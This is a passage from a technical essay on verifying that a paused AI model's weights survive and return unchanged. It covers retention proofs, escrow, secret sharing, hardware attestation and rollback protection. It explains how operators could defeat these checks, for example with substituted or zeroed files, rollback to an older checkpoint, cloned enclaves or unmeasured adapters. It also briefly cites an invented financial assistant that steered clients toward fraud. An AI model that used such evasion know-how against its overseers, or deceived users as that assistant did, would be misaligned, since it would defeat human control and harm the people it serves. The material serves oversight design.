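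Monthly proofs may not be necessary. Retraining would not reproduce exactly the same numbers, so a laboratory that lost every copy of the weights could not get them back. One successful proof on 1 July 2028 would therefore show that nearly all of the file had survived somewhere since January 2027. But with monthly checks, people would learn of a loss while another copy might still exist, and the laboratory could not hide the loss until someone asked for the model.

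### Repairing what the checks miss

An error-correcting code adds redundant blocks, calculated from the original ones, for rebuilding damaged data. Juels and Kaliski give an example of a code that expands each group of 223 blocks to 255 and can repair up to 16 altered blocks per group. This code would enlarge the 2 TB checkpoint by about 14%, to 2.29 TB. The laboratory could then rebuild a single altered block from the rest of its group.

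To ruin the file, an attacker would have to alter 17 blocks in one group. An attacker who knew which blocks belonged together could easily hide this, since a challenge of 460 blocks would detect the damage only about 0.34% of the time. Juels and Kaliski therefore encrypt the blocks and shuffle them, so that the company storing the file cannot recognise the groups. To hit 17 blocks of one group by chance, the company would normally have to alter so many blocks that the challenges would detect the damage.

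Their own scheme uses random values called sentinels instead of tags, and hides them among the encrypted blocks, which look the same. The verifier issues a challenge by naming the positions of some sentinels and asking for their values. A company that has deleted a large part of the file will have deleted many sentinels too.

In the paper's example, adding a million sentinels and the error-correcting code makes a 2 GB file about 15% larger. If each challenge uses 1,000 sentinels, they last for nearly three years of daily challenges. If half a percent of the file is damaged, each challenge has at least a 71% chance of detecting it, by a cautious estimate, and the chance that 12 challenges all miss it is less than one in a million. The chance that this much random damage has made the file unrecoverable is below 1 in 200,000.

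If the whole checkpoint were shuffled, a laboratory would have to unshuffle 2 TB before it could load the model. Ateniese and colleagues instead leave the original blocks in order and encrypt and shuffle only the redundant ones. In their simulations, this arrangement helped an attacker only slightly.

The full hash at the restart, unlike error correction, stops a laboratory from deliberately altering a block and loading the altered version, because any altered block changes the root of the Merkle tree. The digests inside the tree also show which block is wrong, so the laboratory can rebuild it and run the check again.

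### Who keeps the secrets

In both 2007 papers, a customer prepares a file and gives it to a storage company that the customer does not fully trust. A laboratory that archives its own model is both the customer and the storage company. This is a serious problem because the tests are worthless if the party being tested knows the secrets they rely on.

A laboratory that chose the exponent d itself could make up any total M, calculate a matching tag and pass without the file. Cheating would be even simpler with sentinels, because their values do not depend on the file. A laboratory with the key could delete the model and still produce correct answers. An outside auditor would therefore have to visit the laboratory, create the tags or sentinels there, and take the secrets away.

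A Merkle tree needs no secrets, and Juels and Kaliski mention it as a less efficient alternative. But the laboratory would have to reveal the selected blocks, so with 1 MB blocks, every public proof of 460 blocks would release 460 MB of the weights. To avoid this, the laboratory could encrypt the checkpoint first and register the digest of the encrypted file, but it would then also have to prove that it still held the key and that the file decrypted to the right model.

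Ateniese and colleagues offer a version of their tags that anyone can check, although the auditor would still have to create the tags. In that version the laboratory sends the total M itself, which is a mixture of the actual weights and slightly larger than one block. One such proof a month reveals very little. But if outsiders could send unlimited challenges, they could in principle collect enough totals to solve for the weights. A fixed schedule, with challenges drawn from a public source of random numbers, would prevent this.

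*Proof of retention* describes the cryptography as mature and ready to use, with proofs that anyone can check and that reveal nothing about the file. The basic methods are nearly twenty years old, but the versions in the original papers do not provide all of this at once when the laboratory prepares its own file. It would be easier to have an auditor run private checks and publish the results, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

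### A file of zeros

The main objection, which the proposal's author concedes, is that the registered file might contain only zeros. Ateniese and colleagues note that a file of identical blocks needs hardly more storage than a single block, so the laboratory could keep about 1 MB, plus any tags, instead of 2 TB and still produce valid monthly proofs.

Money is a weak motive for this fraud, since the author estimates that it would save a few hundred dollars a year. An honest mistake is more likely, such as archiving the November 2026 checkpoint instead of the final one. A laboratory might also want to get rid of evidence. Juels and Kaliski consider a storage company that loses files because of what is in them, for instance when a court case may call for them. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case, the provider of the financial assistant that steered clients toward fraud would have a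 similar reason. It would more likely register a similar model without the incriminating behaviour than a file of zeros, which anyone who loaded it would immediately recognise as fake.

The author replies that an outside auditor has to certify the original file. An auditor that already has access for safety tests could do this without taking a copy. In December 2026, for example, while the model is still in service, the auditor could hash the checkpoint and load the same files on a machine it controls. It could then send a few hundred prompts to both this machine and the public service and compare the answers.

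A file of zeros would fail this comparison, and a very different model probably would too. A lightly retrained model might pass, because the auditor would have to allow for the variation in an unchanged model's answers. The author admits that it may be hard to prove that a registered file is the model the public used, expects the details to depend on the laboratory's internal records, and treats comparing prompts and responses as the fallback.

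Registering the digest early would help. The proof-of-retention proposal recommends that laboratories post a first proof when they deploy a model, which fits CoSAI's advice to sign as soon as possible. The laboratory would then have to choose the file before it knew of any scandal, and others could later compare the file with answers that users saved in the following months. The laboratory could still deploy one model and register another, but it would have to plan the deception from the start.

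The auditor could record its findings as a signed claim, in the form CoSAI describes, that the files with this root gave answers consistent with the public service's on certain dates. A verifier in 2028 would then rely more on the auditor's competence and honesty than on the laboratory's. That is an improvement if the auditor is independent, and two auditors would be better than one.

None of this obliges the laboratory to restart the model. Juels and Kaliski point out that an archive can pass every test and still refuse to hand over the file. *Proof of retention* favors such proofs over escrow, the deposit of a copy with a third party, because they create no new copies for anyone to steal. But if the laboratory refuses to restart the model or goes out of business, 18 months of valid proofs will not give anyone else the weights.

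## Weight escrow with a third party

In weight escrow, the operator deposits a copy of the weights with a custodian, an outside organisation that releases it only on terms agreed in advance. If its disks later fail, the operator can restart the system from the custodian's copy.

Even if the operator loses nothing, the deposit lets an inspector find out how a file has changed, whereas a regulator with only the signed manifest can tell just that it has. The inspector can compare the weight values in the two copies or give both versions the same prompts. For example, if the operator converted the weights to an 8-bit format and deleted the originals, an inspector could repeat the conversion on the custodian's 16-bit files to test the operator's account of it.

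### What escrow companies offer

Companies have sold escrow for ordinary software for years. Under the standard contract described in Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a developer deposits its source code, and a customer receives it if, for example, the developer goes bankrupt. Escode and a competitor, Codekeeper, now offer the same service for AI systems, and CodeX TechIndex's directory entry *Registrasoft* lists a third provider, in Madrid. The details below are Escode's and Codekeeper's claims about their own services.

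Escode's list for an AI deposit includes the weights, the training settings, a description of the training data's structure, and the hardware and software the model needs. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* also covers prompts, agents and workflows, on the grounds that a customer who recovers only the code gets "a different AI". Codekeeper says it updates each deposit daily and stores it in a form that nobody can edit.

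The companies check deposits at several levels of detail. For the basic file check in Escode's *Deposit Review*, a consultant scans the deposit for viruses, unlocks any encrypted files with credentials from the depositor, opens every file and catalogues it. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* warns that an AI deposit can pass this kind of check and still fail to run because the weights are incomplete or the system depends on something outside the deposit.

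Escode's *Independent Build Verification* goes further by rebuilding the program. The company's staff set up a fresh environment, build the program from the deposited source code and record every step and fix. For a language model, this would test the software that serves the model. Codekeeper's most thorough level adds a test run, in which engineers load the models and check that prompts and workflows behave as expected. Codekeeper also sells a plan in which its AI agents rebuild a deposit up to four times a year.

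A test run is good evidence that the custodian could restart the system. But a similar model would also pass, so an auditor would still have to compare the deposited model with the one the public used.

The usual triggers for release are insolvency, the end of support and a serious breach of contract. Codekeeper suggests that AI customers also negotiate release when a particular model version is retired. The customer sends a request to the custodian, which notifies the developer and allows time for a dispute. Escode's standard terms provide for technical arbitration. After release, the customer may use the material but does not own it. For a paused model, the contract could make failure to restart it by 1 July 2028 a trigger. A regulator, or perhaps a trust acting for the model, could take the customer's place.

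Eighteen months of escrow would cost $11,281 at Codekeeper's lowest prices, or $18,841 with rebuild tests. These prices are for ordinary business applications, and a custodian protecting a trillion-parameter model from serious thieves would surely charge far more.

### Frontier models

No developer appears to have announced that it has put the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in escrow. Codekeeper, an escrow company, tells customers that they cannot deposit the weights of a model they use through a provider. For example, a company that builds on Claude can deposit its own prompts and settings, but Claude's weights stay with Anthropic.

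Cloud providers already hold copies of other companies' models, though to run them rather than to keep them in escrow. AWS's *Data protection* explains that, for its Bedrock service, Amazon copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot access. These copies presumably include the weights. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's models among those on the service. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes a 2023 statement from OpenAI that it shared the weights of its proprietary models only with Microsoft at the time.

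An inspector checking a restart would want a copy that the developer cannot alter. But Amazon holds these copies to serve customers, and has announced no terms for releasing them to anyone else.

Escrow is mandatory in some industries. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, requires domain registry operators to deposit their data with an approved custodian, according to Escode's *Built for Regulatory Alignment*. *Safety cases we can check together* proposes a voluntary version for AI, in which developers deposit files whose hash matches the deployed model and commit in advance to a time for releasing them, such as when public models already surpass the model on every tracked risk.

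### Who can read the deposit

In the simplest arrangement, the custodian receives readable weights and can hash, load and run them without help. However, one break-in or dishonest employee could expose the whole model.

Alternatively, the custodian holds an encrypted file and someone else, such as a law firm, holds the key, so a thief would have to steal from both. But the custodian then can't tell whether the file contains a model or only zeros, which is why Escode's file check needs the depositor's credentials. An auditor would have to inspect the weights before encryption, watch the operator encrypt them, and record the digests of both versions. Losing the key is also a risk, because the custodian's 2 TB file is useless without the law firm's 32-byte key.

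Splitting the key among several custodians reduces that danger:

| Design | What a thief needs | What makes recovery impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Readable weights | The file | Loss of the file |
| Encrypted weights, one key holder | The file and the key | Loss of the file or the key |
| Encrypted weights, key split three-of-five | The file and three shares | Loss of the file or of three shares |

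It may also be possible to split the model instead of the key. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) explores whether a network of participants can train and run a model together, each processing only part of it, without anyone ever having a full set of weights. The design is for models in use, not for archives.

### A key split among five custodians

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a key so that any three of five people can recover it, but any two learn nothing about it. A real key would have about 77 digits, but the method also works with small numbers. Suppose the key is 12 and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 31, a prime number.

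The operator picks two random numbers, say 5 and 3, and uses them with the key to define a curve:

q(x) = 12 + 5x + 3x²

Custodian 1 receives q(1), which is 20. For custodian 2 the sum is 34, so that custodian receives 3, the remainder after dividing by 31. Custodians 3, 4 and 5 receive 23, 18 and 19. The operator then destroys its record of the curve. The key is the curve's value at x = 0, which no custodian has.

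Three custodians can recover the key, because three points determine a curve of this type. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 calculate 3 × 20 − 3 × 3 + 23 = 74, which leaves a remainder of 12. Any other three would use different multipliers and get the same answer.

Two custodians learn nothing about the key from their shares, however much computing power they have. Custodians 1 and 2 can compute 3 × 20 − 3 × 3 = 51, but they have to add the third share, which could be any number from 0 to 30. Each possible share gives a different key, and all are equally likely.

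Five custodians can also find a false share. If custodian 3 reports 24 instead of 23, custodians 1, 2 and 3 calculate a key of 13. The other four shares lie on one curve, which gives the correct key, 12. A curve through the false share can pass through at most two of the others. With only three shares, the custodians would discover the problem only when the file failed to decrypt.

If a key is split among several trustees, spare shares allow it to be recovered when one share is lost. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that the International Association for Cryptologic Research split the key to an online election among three trustees and needed all three parts to count the votes. One trustee lost his part, so the association had to repeat the election, this time requiring two parts out of three. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that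 any two trustees could now collude, and another recommended requiring three parts out of five.

If each custodian has a 10% chance of losing its share during the pause, a scheme that needs all three shares fails 27% of the time. A scheme that needs any two of three shares fails 2.8% of the time, and one that needs any three of five fails 0.9% of the time. These figures assume the losses are independent, which they might not be if the custodians all use the same software.

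Any three custodians can also block a recovery by refusing to take part. Shamir saw this as an advantage for groups whose members distrust each other, because a sizeable minority can stop a decision but a single member cannot. He also suggested replacing the shares regularly by drawing a new curve with the same key. If the custodians replaced the shares between thefts and destroyed the old ones, someone who stole two shares in 2027 and one in 2028 could not combine them.

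An operator could still hand out useless shares at the start, so the auditor should have the custodians test a recovery before the pause, on a machine that erases the key afterwards.

### When the two copies disagree

On 1 July 2028 the inspector asks the operator and the custodian for the root of the checkpoint's Merkle tree, and the two roots differ. The custodian may simply have cut the files into blocks of 4 MB instead of 1 MB, which would produce a different root even if the files were identical. If the inspector rules this out, either one of the copies has changed or they were never the same.

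A record from before the dispute is the best way to settle it. This could be a receipt for the root that the operator and the custodian both signed in January 2027, or the manifest, if the regulator has it. If only the custodian's copy matches the record, the operator has to explain its changes or restart from the deposit. If only the operator's copy matches, the restart can go ahead and the custodian needs a new copy. If neither matches, both copies may have changed, or the record may belong to another version, such as the one from November 2026.

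Without such a record, an inspector who finds that the two copies differ cannot tell which one is correct. The Merkle trees can still show where the copies differ. Starting at the root, the two sides compare the pair of digests below each mismatch and follow the one that differs. To find a single differing block, each side needs to reveal only 42 digests, or 1,344 bytes.

If the copies differ by just one bit, a storage fault is the likely cause, and the value of the affected weight may show which copy is damaged. In one common 16-bit format, a single flipped bit can turn a weight of 0.01 into a number with 37 digits, which is far too large for a working model. A flip in the last bit changes the weight too little to show which copy is damaged, but it also hardly affects the model.

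If almost every weight differs slightly, one copy has probably had more training. To find out which copy served the public in December 2026, the inspector would need both the operator's training records and answers that users saved at the time, though light retraining might not show in those answers.

Matching roots can also mislead if the deposit is updated after the pause. Codekeeper's daily updates suit a business that always wants the latest version, but if the operator secretly altered its checkpoint in 2027, the altered files would enter the next day's deposit and the two copies would match. The custodian of a paused model should therefore close the deposit on the day of the pause, or at least keep the January version separately.

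### The risks of another copy

Every readable copy gives thieves another target. The research organisation RAND (2024) warns in its report on securing model weights that even comprehensive security fails if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. To use invented figures, if a laboratory had a 1% chance of losing its weights to thieves and a custodian had a 5% chance, the combined chance of theft would be nearly 6%. An escrow company that normally stores business software may well be easier to rob than a frontier laboratory. A theft is also permanent, since nobody can recall a leaked model.

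Encryption and split keys make theft much harder, but they conflict with the top security level in RAND's scheme, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. That level forbids any system for retrieving keys, and splitting a key so that three custodians can rebuild it creates one. The conflict had no practical effect in 2024, when RAND judged that nobody could yet reach this level, but it would if a laboratory tried to reach it.

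Thorough verification increases the exposure of the weights. A custodian would need at least 25 chips with 80 GB of memory each to load the 2 TB checkpoint, and the readable weights would be on those machines throughout the test. A custodian able to run the model could also use it secretly, so an inspector would have to investigate two organisations to rule that out.

Tests also go out of date. A successful run in January 2027 shows that the model worked on the machines available then. Eighteen months later, similar machines should still be easy to find. After thirty years, the operator might have to rewrite the serving software for different chips and declare the changes. Escode's record of the required hardware would help with that work but would not supply the hardware.

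A custodian could lose the file or go out of business. To guard against this, the operator could place encrypted copies with two or three custodians, which adds little risk of theft as long as the key stays safe. Collusion is harder to prevent. The operator and a custodian could agree to replace both their copies, and only a digest held by someone else would reveal the change.

### Escrow or retention proofs

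*Proof of retention* calls its method "strictly safer than escrow". This is true with respect to theft, because the proofs don't require a second copy of the weights, and even an encrypted copy held in escrow adds some risk.

The proofs are no remedy, however, if the operator deletes every copy or refuses to restart the model. Escrow can help in both cases, provided the contract covers them and the custodian is willing to enforce it against the operator. It could also preserve a model after its developer closes. Anthropic's firm commitment to keep its models' weights, for example, lasts only as long as the company exists.

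Whether escrow or retention proofs are better depends on why the model is off. Escrow makes more sense for an old model that freely available models have overtaken, because theft would do little harm and deletion would be permanent. If the operator paused the model because it was dangerous, a leak could be much worse than a loss, so retention proofs look preferable.

An operator can also combine both methods by requiring monthly proofs from the custodian. The 2007 schemes work better here than they do for a laboratory's own archive, because the operator can withhold the secret values from the custodian. If the custodian's copy failed a test, the operator could replace it while the operator's own copy was still intact.

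## Hardware attestation and the Attestable Audits prototype

On 1 July 2028 the operator could show an inspector one checkpoint and answer requests with another. Hardware attestation makes this fraud harder because the processor records which software has started and signs the record with a key that the operator cannot read.

### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the area's memory and protects it from tampering, even by the operating system or the machine's administrator. Early TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protected single programs. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. It can be large enough to run a language model.

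When a TEE starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. This digest is the measurement. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write an attestation as:

σ = Sign_sk(Hash(Code), nonce)

Here sk is a secret key that stays inside the hardware, Hash(Code) is the measurement, and the nonce is the verifier's fresh random value. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists the three checks the verifier makes. The signature must lead back to the chip maker's certificate, the measurement must match a reference value the verifier trusts, and the nonce must be the one the verifier just sent.

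The hardware measures only the software present at launch, and a 2 TB checkpoint is normally loaded later. The program inside the TEE therefore hashes the weights and passes the digest to the hardware, which includes it in a signed statement. The verifier can trust this digest because it has already checked the program that computed it.

Large models also need GPUs, the chips that do most of their calculations. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode and produce their own attestation reports. If the operator attached an ordinary GPU instead, the verifier would notice the missing report.

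### What the verifier has to trust

The verifier has to trust the chip maker most of all. Duddu and He assume that everyone accepts any statement signed with the manufacturer's key, so a dishonest manufacturer, or a thief with its keys, could falsely attest that a program had run. A verifier could ask for the same check to be run on hardware from two manufacturers. That would make a false result less likely, but the weights would be in two kinds of TEE, and a flaw in either could expose them.

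A reference measurement is useful only if the verifier knows which software it corresponds to. Anyone can build an open-source program and compute its digest, but a laboratory's serving software is usually private, so an auditor would have to read the source code, build the program and record the digest. That record will be out of date by July 2028, because the operator will have installed security updates, each of which changes the measurement, and the auditor will have to review the new version. The verifier should not insist on the 2026 version, because it may contain flaws that attackers have since learned to use.

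Physical security is particularly difficult in a restart, because the operator whose claims are in doubt may own the machines and have sole access to them for 18 months. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) exclude physical attacks from the threats they consider in *PAL*M*, a design for attesting what large models do. They also exclude side channels, indirect signs such as timing that can reveal secrets, though they acknowledge that attackers can use them to obtain keys. A verifier could reduce the physical risk by requiring the restart to happen in a data centre that the operator does not control.

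### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype at the University of Cambridge for the related problem of showing a user that the model answering is the one that passed a safety audit. The model's provider will not reveal the weights, and the auditor will not reveal the test questions, because a provider who knew them could train the model to pass. A regulator and the auditor agree on the test code and data beforehand. The prototype then brings the weights and test questions together only inside a TEE, which the paper calls an enclave.

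The audit has four steps:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a pair of keys. The hardware signs a statement covering the image and the public key.
2. The provider checks this statement and encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can read them. The auditor does the same with the test code and data.
3. The enclave runs the tests in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops the test code or the model from interfering with the rest of the software.
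4. The enclave hashes the weights and the test material. The hardware signs a statement linking these digests to the overall result, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

When a user later wants to talk to the model, a new enclave fetches the published statements and includes them in its own attestation. The provider sends the encrypted weights again. The enclave hashes them and shuts down if the digest differs from the audited one. Otherwise it answers the user's prompts, and each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model's digest, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

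The Cambridge team designed Attestable Audits to prove that a particular set of weights earned a particular score, and that the same weights produced a particular answer. It cannot show that the tests were good. Bicakci likewise writes that attestation in a system for assessing grant applications "does not certify that the model made a good decision".

Schnabl and colleagues suggest some uses for the system that resemble verifying a paused model, though they did not design it for that purpose. After an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court which model had been driving. The enclave's check would also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version of a model, which could easily happen when an operator restarts one after 18 months.

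### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, which had no GPU. It used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, reduced to 4 bits per parameter to save memory. The team tested 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU for multiple-choice questions, XSum for summaries, and ToxicChat for responses to toxic requests. They repeated the tests on two ordinary machines and on a GPU, which ran the model in a 16-bit format.

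| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary machine, same number of cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary machine, same hourly price | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Each token cost about 2.2 times as much in the enclave as on an ordinary machine with the same number of cores. The paper's headline comparison with GPUs, a factor of 21.7, understates the difference. By the paper's own prices, that is the ratio between an ordinary machine and the GPU, while the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. Most of that gap comes from running a language model without a GPU, and little of it from the enclave. The prototype was also slow, and would take nearly two minutes to produce a 200-token answer.

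The enclave itself did not noticeably reduce the model's accuracy. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences in accuracy among the first three setups to randomness in the model's answers. The model was more accurate on the GPU partly because it ran there at full precision.

### Proving where a compressed model came from

The enclave had room only for a reduced model, so the team designed another protocol to link it to the original. In this protocol, an enclave receives the full model, converts it to lower precision and hashes both versions. The hardware then signs a statement linking the two hashes.

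This would help if the hypothetical operator converted its checkpoint to 8 bits and deleted the originals. A verifier could rely on the hardware's signature and its own review of the conversion program instead of the operator's word. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested this kind of conversion with a GPU. Converting an eight-billion-parameter model took 813 seconds with the extra hashing and signing and 774 seconds without. Their statement also covers the tokenizer and the conversion settings.

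Two models whose digests are linked may still behave differently. In a separate test that Schnabl and colleagues ran outside the enclave, a 4-bit version scored 56.2% on MMLU and an 8-bit version scored 57.5%, counting only valid answers. A 2-bit version gave many more invalid answers. An audit of a compressed model is therefore only approximate evidence about the original.

### Applying the design to a restart

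No one appears to have used attestation to verify the return of a paused model. The following adaptation of the Cambridge design to the restart on 1 July 2028 is untested.

Before the pause, an auditor watches the operator encrypt the checkpoint. The auditor records the digest of the encrypted files and the root of the readable ones, which the regulator keeps along with the decryption key. The restart then goes as follows:

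1. The regulator sends a nonce.
2. The operator starts the approved serving software in a TEE. The software creates a pair of keys, and the hardware signs the measurement, the nonce and the public key.
3. The regulator checks this statement and the reports from the GPUs.
4. The software hashes the encrypted checkpoint, and the hardware signs the digest. The regulator compares it with the one recorded before the pause.
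5. If they match, the regulator encrypts the decryption key so that only this TEE can read it, and sends it. If they differ, the regulator keeps the key and the model cannot start.
6. The software decrypts the weights into protected memory, hashes them and stops unless they match the recorded root.
7. From then on, the hardware signs a statement with every answer that links it to the prompt and the model's digest.

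The nonce here protects against replayed statements. Schnabl and colleagues omit this protection from their published protocols but say that a real system would need it. Chantasantitam and colleagues include a fresh challenge in theirs. They also used software for checking security protocols to confirm that nobody can forge or replay a statement undetected if the hardware is trustworthy.

Hashing a 15 GB model took about 27 seconds in the Attestable Audits prototype. At that rate, hashing the 2 TB checkpoint once would take an hour, though hashing many parts at once would be faster. The software does not need to rehash the weights for every answer as long as they stay in protected memory. When Chantasantitam and colleagues asked a model 50 questions in one session, hashing and signing took 11% of the total time, compared with two-thirds when they produced a proof for a single request.

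The recorded digests must also cover the configuration, tokenizer, chat template and system prompt. According to Bicakci, Microsoft Azure already runs a confidential service for language models, with a public policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, serving software and system prompt. Anthropic has also published a technical approach to confidential serving, but does not appear to have applied it to retiring a model or bringing one back.

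Signed answers would be useful in a case like the return of Claude Fable 5, when a new classifier sent some requests to Claude Opus 4.8. If each answer included the digest of the model that produced it, a user could see the switch without relying on Anthropic's notices.

Holding back the key does less to rule out secret use, because an operator that trained and served the model on ordinary machines could have kept a readable copy and could run it without asking the regulator. Every start would require the key only if the weights had never left TEEs in readable form since training. In that case, the regulator's record of when it released the key would also be a record of when the model ran.

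### Software that loads later

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which an important part of the system is not measured. A developer runs an AI agent as a chatbot and claims that a guardrail, a program that checks requests and responses, protects users. The guardrail starts inside a TEE, and the hardware measures it. The developer's private agent loads afterwards and is not measured, so the developer can prove that the guardrail ran without revealing how the agent works.

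In simulated attacks, verification caught all 10 altered guardrails, all 100 altered attestations and all 100 altered responses. Signing took about a tenth of a second. The guardrail checks and the agent's responses took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary machine.

This proves little, according to the paper. One guardrail recognised only 54% of unsafe content, and a dishonest developer could study its public code to find ways around it. A flaw in the measured program might let the unmeasured agent bypass the guardrail. The language model behind the agent ran on an outside company's servers, which users would have to trust separately. The paper therefore warns developers not to advertise proof of a guardrail as proof of safety.

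The same gap could compromise a restart. If the operator loaded an adapter after the TEE had hashed the main checkpoint, the model's answers would change but the signed digest of the main weights would not. The serving software therefore has to measure or refuse anything loaded later, and the auditor has to read the code to confirm that it does. The auditor should also check that the software does not forward prompts to a machine outside the TEE.

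Duddu and He's Trusted Model Environment lets several parties query private data through a language model. The TEE hides the data from the server's owner, but the model can still repeat it in an answer, so Duddu and He add special training and a filter to prevent this. Weights can also leak a little through answers, and Schnabl and colleagues list this as a remaining weakness of their own design.

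### Rollback

If the serving software accepted any checkpoint the operator had signed, it would load the November 2026 checkpoint instead of the final one, and the hardware would correctly attest that it had done so.

A TEE cannot detect the switch by itself, because it starts with empty memory and reads its state from disks that the operator controls. *Rollbaccine* (2025), a paper on protecting stored data, points out that a restarted program cannot tell whether someone rolled back its disk or an ordinary crash left the disk in that state.

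The usual solution is a monotonic counter, a number in secure hardware that can only go up. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that hashes its entire state into one digest whenever the state changes, joins the digest to the counter's current value, then hashes and signs the result. If the November checkpoint is numbered 41 and the final one 42, the counter reads 42 at the restart, so the system rejects the November checkpoint even though its signature is valid.

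Early versions of Intel's SGX had such counters, but Burke and colleagues note that TDX and AMD's SEV do not. *CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for confidential virtual machines, also has to get its counter from an outside service that the user trusts. Some platforms keep counters in a separate chip, but *Hello Again* (2026) reports that researchers with physical access defeated this protection on Intel and AMD machines.

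An outside record is simpler for a paused model. The model's state should not change for 547 days, so the regulator needs to store only one digest, marked as the latest version on 1 January 2027. Because this record does not depend on the operator's hardware, it will still work if the operator replaces its machines before the restart.

Counters are more useful for a system that keeps changing until it is paused, such as an agent that keeps notes. *CVM-Store* saves changes in batches and confirms each batch with the trusted counter. A crash can lose at most one batch in its stricter mode and two in a faster mode. An operator pausing such an agent should wait for the last batch to be confirmed before switching it off. Otherwise the restored agent might lack its most recent notes, and nobody could prove that they had existed.

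The operator may have a good reason to restore an earlier version, for instance if the final round of training made the model dangerous. Burke and colleagues' system, Rebound, allows a rollback if an agreed policy permits it, and keeps a protected record of who ordered it and why. The operator can also bar particular versions from being restored. In tests with software releases, Rebound added less than a second to simple jobs and less than 5% to longer ones. It has no published test on model checkpoints, but the principle applies, because a restart from the November checkpoint can be faithful if the operator declares it.

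None of this stops the operator from running two copies of the latest version at once. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, studied 72 designs that use Intel's SGX and found that roughly 20% were vulnerable to this kind of copying, including some that used counters. At a restart, one machine could answer the regulator's nonce correctly while another ran the same model for another purpose.

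### Whether a large model fits

Confidential computing now supports several GPUs working together, which a trillion-parameter model would need. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it did not, but Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models across eight B200 GPUs in one machine, with encrypted connections between them. A verifier can check the whole setup using a signed statement from the processor and attestation from the GPUs.

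With suitable settings, confidential mode slowed model serving by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Standard software without those settings could lose 30% to 40% of its speed. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has a commercial interest in the technology, but they also cite a similar result from NVIDIA. They did not test whether the protection can withstand an attack or measure how long attestation takes.

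The largest model they tested had 397 billion parameters. Each GPU had 183 GB of usable memory, so the eight together had 1,464 GB. The hypothetical operator's 16-bit checkpoint, at 2 TB, would not fit. An 8-bit version would take about 1 TB and leave over 400 GB for the model's working data. To get an attested restart on one such machine, the operator would have to convert the weights and declare the change.

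The 16-bit version would need at least 11 of these GPUs, which would require a second machine. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines, which they expect to be harder to handle in confidential mode. *PAL*M* assumes that the weights fit in GPU memory and leaves proofs for training across several machines to later work.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) that putting the whole process inside TEEs is impractical for large models. Such models often run on several machines, training needs far more memory than serving, and many kinds of AI chip have no reliable TEE. Duddu and He, however, consider it practical to run large models in TEEs on the major clouds. The B200 results support Duddu and He on serving a model that fits in one machine. Jin and Zhang's objection still looks sound for bigger models and for most large-scale training.

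Jin, Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative, AFTUNE, that uses a TEE only for spot checks. While the model runs on ordinary GPUs, the provider records the intermediate results that pass between groups of layers (the successive stages of the model's calculation) and sends their digests to the client. The client then picks some of the groups at random, so the provider has to send its digests before it knows which groups will be checked. A TEE on an ordinary processor loads the weights for each selected group, checks them against their digests, repeats the calculation and compares the results.

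AFTUNE divides fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, into blocks by layer and training step. If the provider tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the client checked 10, the chance of catching it would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Recording the evidence made fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model 11% to 28% slower. A provider that replaced the entire model would be easier to catch, since every group of layers would have the wrong weights.

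Small changes to the calculation are harder to detect because different chips round numbers differently, and the client has to tolerate those differences. When a model runs in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the tolerance has to be so large that an attacker can hide changes within it. A 32-bit format makes the rounding errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, but it would double the memory needed for the operator's weights to 4 TB.

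## Time-lock encryption: Rivest's 1999 puzzle and the drand network

If a regulator holds the key to an encrypted checkpoint, it can release the key early, lose it or refuse to hand it over. Time-lock encryption removes this dependence on one key holder. It makes content unreadable until a set time, even to the person who encrypted it, and readable afterwards whether or not that person agrees.

*Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes two ways to keep encrypted data unreadable until a set time. Someone can hide the key behind a calculation that takes a known amount of time, or rely on agents who promise to publish keys on schedule. The paper's suggested uses include sealed auction bids and diaries that nobody could read for fifty years. No laboratory appears to have time-locked a paused model.

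### A calculation that more computers cannot speed up

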